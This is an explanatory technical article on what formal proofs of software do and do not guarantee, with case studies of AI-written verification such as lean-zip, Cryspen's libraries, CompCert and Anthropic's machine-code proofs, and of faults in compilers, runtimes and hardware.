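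Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* shows how people can miss such faults even when looking for them. The company had Claude Opus verify the mathematics in a paper about a system called VEIL. The work uncovered a bug and took one to two times as long as writing the paper. But a mistake in the trusted base made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim. Claude happened to prove the stronger version internally, so no false claim resulted. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool that presented the statements to reviewers more clearly, and it recommends building one early.

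Proving many obligations doesn't replace a review of the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes 77,700 lines of security software written by a coding agent, with 49,280 proved obligations, but several critical defects escaped proof. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, asked what proofs about software give its users. Someone who sees only the word "verified" can't tell whether the theorem covers the failures they care about.

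The saving is real if a person who knows what the program is for reads the specification carefully, but it is mostly an illusion if one model writes the specification, the code and the proof, and nobody examines the specification. Deriving the specification from material that people have already reviewed reduces the risk. Anthropic did this with existing fuzz tests. Examples can help readers who don't know formal logic. A user who can't interpret the definition of a permutation can still see that a specification is wrong if it accepts [] as the sorted form of [3, 1, 2].

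## What the proof assumes about compilers, runtimes and hardware

A program with the right specification and a valid proof can still misbehave when it runs. A kernel usually checks statements about a mathematical object, such as a Lean function, but a processor executes machine code. Up to five steps lie between that object and the machine code, and each belongs to the trusted base unless somebody verifies it or checks its results.

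| Step | What users trust | Example of a failure | How to reduce the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into the prover's language | The translated function behaves like the source | A subtraction fails in the prover but wraps around in the program | Write the program in the prover's language, or prove that the two versions agree |
| Compilation or extraction | The machine code behaves like the text it came from | The compiler deletes a check that it wrongly considers unnecessary | A verified compiler, a check of each compilation, or a proof about the machine code |
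| Runtime library | Memory allocation, input and output work as the proof assumes | The runtime reserves too little memory for a file | Verify the runtime, or include it in the code the proof covers |
| Operating system | System calls behave as the model describes | A call returns an error code that the model omits | Use a verified kernel such as seL4 |
| Processor | Each instruction does what the manual states | A fault flips a bit in memory | Verify the chip design, and use memory that corrects errors |

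The Ethereum Foundation publishes a similar list for its Lean proofs about SP1, a system that runs programs and produces cryptographic evidence that they ran correctly. The list includes the tools that translate SP1's rules and the official specification of RISC-V, an open processor design, into Lean. It also includes any later processing, the theorem statements and their axioms, and Lean's runtime if someone executes a program in Lean.

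### Taking the compiler out of the trusted base

CompCert is a C compiler that Leroy and colleagues verified in Rocq. Its main theorem concerns source programs without undefined behavior, meaning operations to which the C standard gives no meaning, such as reading outside an array. Write Beh(*P*) for the set of behaviors that a program *P* can show, including its outputs and whether it stops. If the compiler turns such a source program *S* into machine code *C*, then:

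Beh(*C*) ⊆ Beh(*S*)

A proof that every behavior of the source program *S* meets the specification therefore also holds for the compiled code *C*. The theorem allows *C* to have fewer behaviors than *S*, because the C language leaves some choices open, such as the order in which parts of an expression are evaluated, and the compiler may settle on one.

A verified compiler's guarantee covers only the parts that were verified. In 2011, researchers tested C compilers on random programs generated by Csmith. They found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but found some in its unverified front end, according to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Verified compilers exist for few languages. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* announces a project to build one with AI for Solidity, a language for programs on the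 Ethereum blockchain. One of the project's first tasks is to define precisely what Solidity programs mean.

Translation validation checks each compilation instead of verifying the compiler. A separate tool tries to prove that the binary behaves like its source, much as the Isabelle proofs for Boogie check each run of its obligation generator. The original seL4 proof assumed a correct compiler, but Microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) reports that binary verification has removed this assumption for RISC-V processors. Binary verification also removes the risk that the kernel's developers and the compiler's developers interpret C differently.

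Differences between the proof's model of C and the compiler's can matter even when the compiler has no bug. Suppose a programmer detects overflow with the test *x* + 1 < *x*, where *x* is a signed integer. If the proof models addition as wrapping around, the test works in that model. But a C compiler may assume that signed overflow never happens and delete the test. The binary would then lack the check, even though the proof about the source would still be valid under its model of C.

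A third option is to write machine-level code directly. *evm.asm*, an early experiment, does this for programs that validate Ethereum blocks. According to zkSecurity, AI agents write RISC-V assembly and prove it correct in Lean, with no C or Rust in between. Assembly is laborious for people to write, but proofs about it are simpler in some ways. zkSecurity points out that they only have to track values in registers and memory, with no objects, variable scopes or undefined overflow. However, the code works on only one type of processor, and users still have to trust the Lean model of that processor.

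### A buffer overflow beneath a verified library

Lean-zip is the zlib conversion with the round-trip theorem, de Moura's example of AI-written verified software. Around April 2026, the blogger at kirancodes.me had a Claude agent look for bugs in it. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the library 105,823,818 times. The agent also used tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 malicious files based on known attacks on zlib.

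No memory errors were found in lean-zip's own code, but a buffer overflow was found in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 bytes for a header plus *n* for the data. It computes this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around at 2⁶⁴. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, too few even for the header. It then copies data from the file into that space and overwrites whatever comes after it. A 156-byte ZIP file that declares a compressed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 is enough to trigger the bug.

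Every version of Lean 4 released up to then had the bug, and a fix was pending. The blogger writes that it affects every Lean program that allocates a byte array, but an attacker can exploit it only if they have some way to choose the array's size.

The agent also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive parser. The parser requests as much memory as the file's header declares, without checking that number against the file's actual size. A tiny file whose header declares several exabytes of content therefore makes the program run out of memory. The proofs cover only compression and decompression, not this parser.

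Whether these bugs count against the proof depends on what people thought it covered. The theorem is still true of the Lean functions it describes, but it never covered the archive parser, and it assumed a correct runtime. The blogger accepts this and considers the lack of memory errors in the application code the more remarkable result. But the blogger had understood de Moura's announcement to mean that lean-zip was verified "end to end" and free of implementation bugs. That isn't true of the program people run, since a 156-byte file could corrupt its memory.

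The clean result for the application code is also limited evidence that the proof helped. Lean's type system rules out most memory errors in ordinary code, so a library with no theorems might have done just as well. In its report, the agent credited the type system. Fuzzers that look for crashes would also miss a file that decompressed to the wrong data, which is the failure the theorem rules out.

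A more hostile dispute arose in February 2026 over libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) lists several flaws, including a missing check in the hpke-rs library, which two parties use to compute a shared secret. Certain malicious inputs make the secret all zeros, so an attacker knows it, and the standard requires the program to abort. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), which gives only one side's account, claims that Cryspen closed Symbolic Software's proposed fixes and accused it of acting in bad faith. A missing check refutes a proof only if the theorem covered that code and its specification required the check, so the problem may lie more in how Cryspen presented its products than in its proofs.

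### Rust code translated into Lean

Cryspen also maintains Hax. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used Hax and one other tool to translate eight pieces of cryptographic code from Rust into Lean. The code came from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, which, like SP1, developers use to produce evidence of correct execution. It included finite-field arithmetic, polynomial evaluation and a 32-bit addition with carry.

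For the other tool, Aeneas, a companion program first converts the Rust into a simpler intermediate language, which Aeneas then turns into Lean functions. Each function returns a value, a failure (where the Rust program would stop with an error) or a marker for a run that never ends. People or AI systems then prove theorems about these functions, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

One of the functions calculates how many times to halve data in one round of a protocol. In the simplest case, the data would take *h* halvings to reach size 1, and the protocol stops when *f* halvings remain. If each round allows at most *m* halvings, the function returns the smaller of *h* − *f* and *m*. For *h* = 20, *f* = 5 and *m* = 4, it returns 4. The AI prover Aleph proved that the result never exceeds *m* and, in this simplest case, that it never exceeds *h* − *f* if *h* > *f*.

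The assumption *h* > *f* matters because Hax translates the subtraction into one that fails if the result would be negative. Rust debug builds do the same, but release builds, which users normally run, wrap around by default. With *h* = 5, *f* = 8 and *m* = 4, the Lean version fails. A release build would compute 2⁶⁴ − 3, take the smaller of this and 4, and return 4, although no halvings remain. Aleph's theorem excludes this case, so the code that calls the function has to ensure that *h* > *f*. A theorem that relied on the failure to stop bad values could be true in Lean but not hold for the release build.

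Klaus and colleagues write that AI output cannot compromise soundness, since the kernel checks every proof. This is true of the proofs, but the kernel never examines the Rust code, so it can't detect a wrong translation. The route has three main gaps:

- Aeneas relies on Rust's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that restricts how different parts of a program share data. The method therefore doesn't cover unsafe Rust, in which programmers can bypass some of these restrictions. It also depends on the compiler enforcing the rules, and the compiler has had type-safety bugs.
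- An independent analysis found Rust patterns that Hax translates incorrectly. Klaus and colleagues used it only for simple functions with bounded loops, for which they consider it reliable.
- When a tool couldn't handle a function, the researchers sometimes rewrote the function in a simpler form. The proof then applies to the rewritten version.

A further proof can show that a verified model matches the actual code. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof about the rules that a blockchain uses to check account balances. At first the proof covered only a model of these rules. The company later proved that the actual C++ function is equivalent to the model. The model was useful even without that step, because work on the proof exposed a design bug early.

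### Rocq code translated into C++

Code can also be translated in the opposite direction. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had AI agents use Rocq to write an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of a 32-bit RISC-V processor and prove it correct, then extract it to C++. Running on Claude Opus 4.7, the agents finished in 30 minutes without human help. They wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, from which a tool called Crane produced 2,848 lines of C++. A version of the system that used Dafny did not complete verification in the same time. Fang and Xiong suggest that Rocq helped because it showed the agents what remained to be proved after a failed attempt, whereas Dafny's solver often timed out.

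A typical instruction, JALR, jumps to an address and stores a return address in a register. The agents proved that the jump target and the stored address are correct. They also proved that memory and all other registers stay unchanged, because an instruction that sets both addresses correctly could still corrupt something else.

These theorems apply to the C++ only if Crane preserves the meaning of the Rocq code, which Fang and Xiong assume. Arithmetic is one possible source of error. Rocq's integers are unbounded, but the extracted program stores them in signed 64-bit variables, which can hold values up to about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. The basic instructions work on 32-bit values and include no multiplication, so their results fit. A new instruction that multiplied two 32-bit values could produce a result as large as about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The Rocq proof would still be valid, but the C++ program could overflow.

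A small layer of ordinary, unverified C++ handles input and output, so the researchers tested the complete program. It passed all 265 tests, and 12 hours of fuzzing with 98.2 million inputs produced no crashes or hangs. But a language model wrote the tests, so they may repeat its errors about the instruction set, and the fuzzing wouldn't detect an instruction that returned the wrong number.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems about machine code

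Anthropic and Theorem avoided both translation and extraction by proving theorems about compiled RISC-V programs. They started from fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. A fuzz test contains a short program, called an entry point, that passes an input to the library. Claude turned the expected outcome of such a test into a specification for all inputs *b*:

length(*b*) < 64 MB ⇒ the program exits normally on *b*

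A proof that a program exits normally rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. According to EconoTimes, Claude wrote such proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, Rocq's kernel checked them, and the project took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, three times the length of the seL4 proof, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*. People still need to review the specifications and the models of the processor and operating system.

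Because the theorems concern machine code, a compiler bug that caused a crash would make the proof fail. The programs are also statically linked, so each binary contains the library code it needs, and a fault like the one in Lean's runtime would be within the proof's scope.

Proof attempts also revealed where the specifications were false. RBC-Ukraine reports that the project uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs, and gives these examples:

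- A counter that drops below zero during decompression and can cause a write outside the permitted memory.
- A fault in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.
- A read outside the permitted memory that depends on the order of operations on open files.
- A vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.
- A logic error that lets a download exceed its size limit.

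Proof can catch bugs that fuzzers are unlikely to reach, such as the one in the image decoder. Fuzzers usually try small inputs, because large ones take longer to run and offer far more combinations. Anthropic writes that some of the bugs had escaped detection for years.

Claude repaired bugs in some libraries and then proved the corrected versions, so those theorems don't apply to unrepaired copies. Anthropic is publishing proofs for the programs that needed no changes, specifications for those it could not prove, and previously unpublished trusted components. It has also invited others to verify the results, but until they do, the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, whose model wrote the proofs.

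The stated limits also exclude many ordinary uses of the libraries. The model covers only single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified account of Linux. Most desktop computers and phones use processors other than RISC-V, so they run different binaries compiled from the same source. A bug introduced by the compiler for one of those processors would not appear in the RISC-V binary. Extending the result to those binaries would require a new proof, or a verified or validated compilation, for each processor. A library may also have functions that none of its fuzz tests call.

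### What machine models leave out

Most machine models describe the values that a program computes, not how long it takes. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret 16-byte key, one byte at a time, and stops at the first difference. It returns the right answer for every guess, so it meets its specification. But the comparison takes slightly longer for each correct byte before the first difference. An attacker who can measure this can find each byte in at most 256 guesses, and the whole key in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096. Without the timing, the attacker could need up to 256¹⁶ = 2¹²⁸ guesses.

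The usual remedy is to write the program so that its sequence of branches and memory addresses is the same for any two secrets. Verifying this means comparing pairs of runs, as Dai and colleagues did for chip designs. A proof about source code may not be enough, because a compiler could turn a comparison that always reads all 16 bytes back into one that stops early. CompCert's theorem as stated above would permit this change, since Beh(*P*) doesn't include running time. Even a proof about machine code depends on assumptions about how long each instruction takes.

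A proof about a concurrent program may not hold on a real machine if the processor allows results that the proof's model excludes. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 0. One processor core sets *x* to 1 and then reads *y*, while another sets *y* to 1 and then reads *x*. If the cores take turns in any order, the last of the four steps is a read that comes after both writes, so at least one core reads 1. But many processors hold a write in a buffer before other cores can see it, so both cores can read 0. If each core read the other's variable to check whether the other was using a file, both could use the file at once. A model for concurrent programs has to include these delays, which makes proofs harder.

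Most models also assume that the hardware works. If a fault flips one bit of `hi` in a binary search, the value can change from 5 to 1,073,741,829, and the next pass reads far outside the array. The components that protect a computer can also have flaws. Caliptra is a design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that checks other software before it starts. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers found a flaw in Caliptra's update process that could let it run unchecked firmware. A proof about an application would not cover this flaw.

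Will Wilson, the head of the software-testing company Antithesis, makes the same point about hardware faults and adds user errors. According to Inc. Russia, his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further flaws in the code. Antithesis has a commercial interest in promoting testing, and the account gives no details of the flaws. They may have been in parts that no theorem covered, in the specifications, or in layers below those the proof modelled. Tests that run the finished program on real hardware can reveal all three kinds of flaw.
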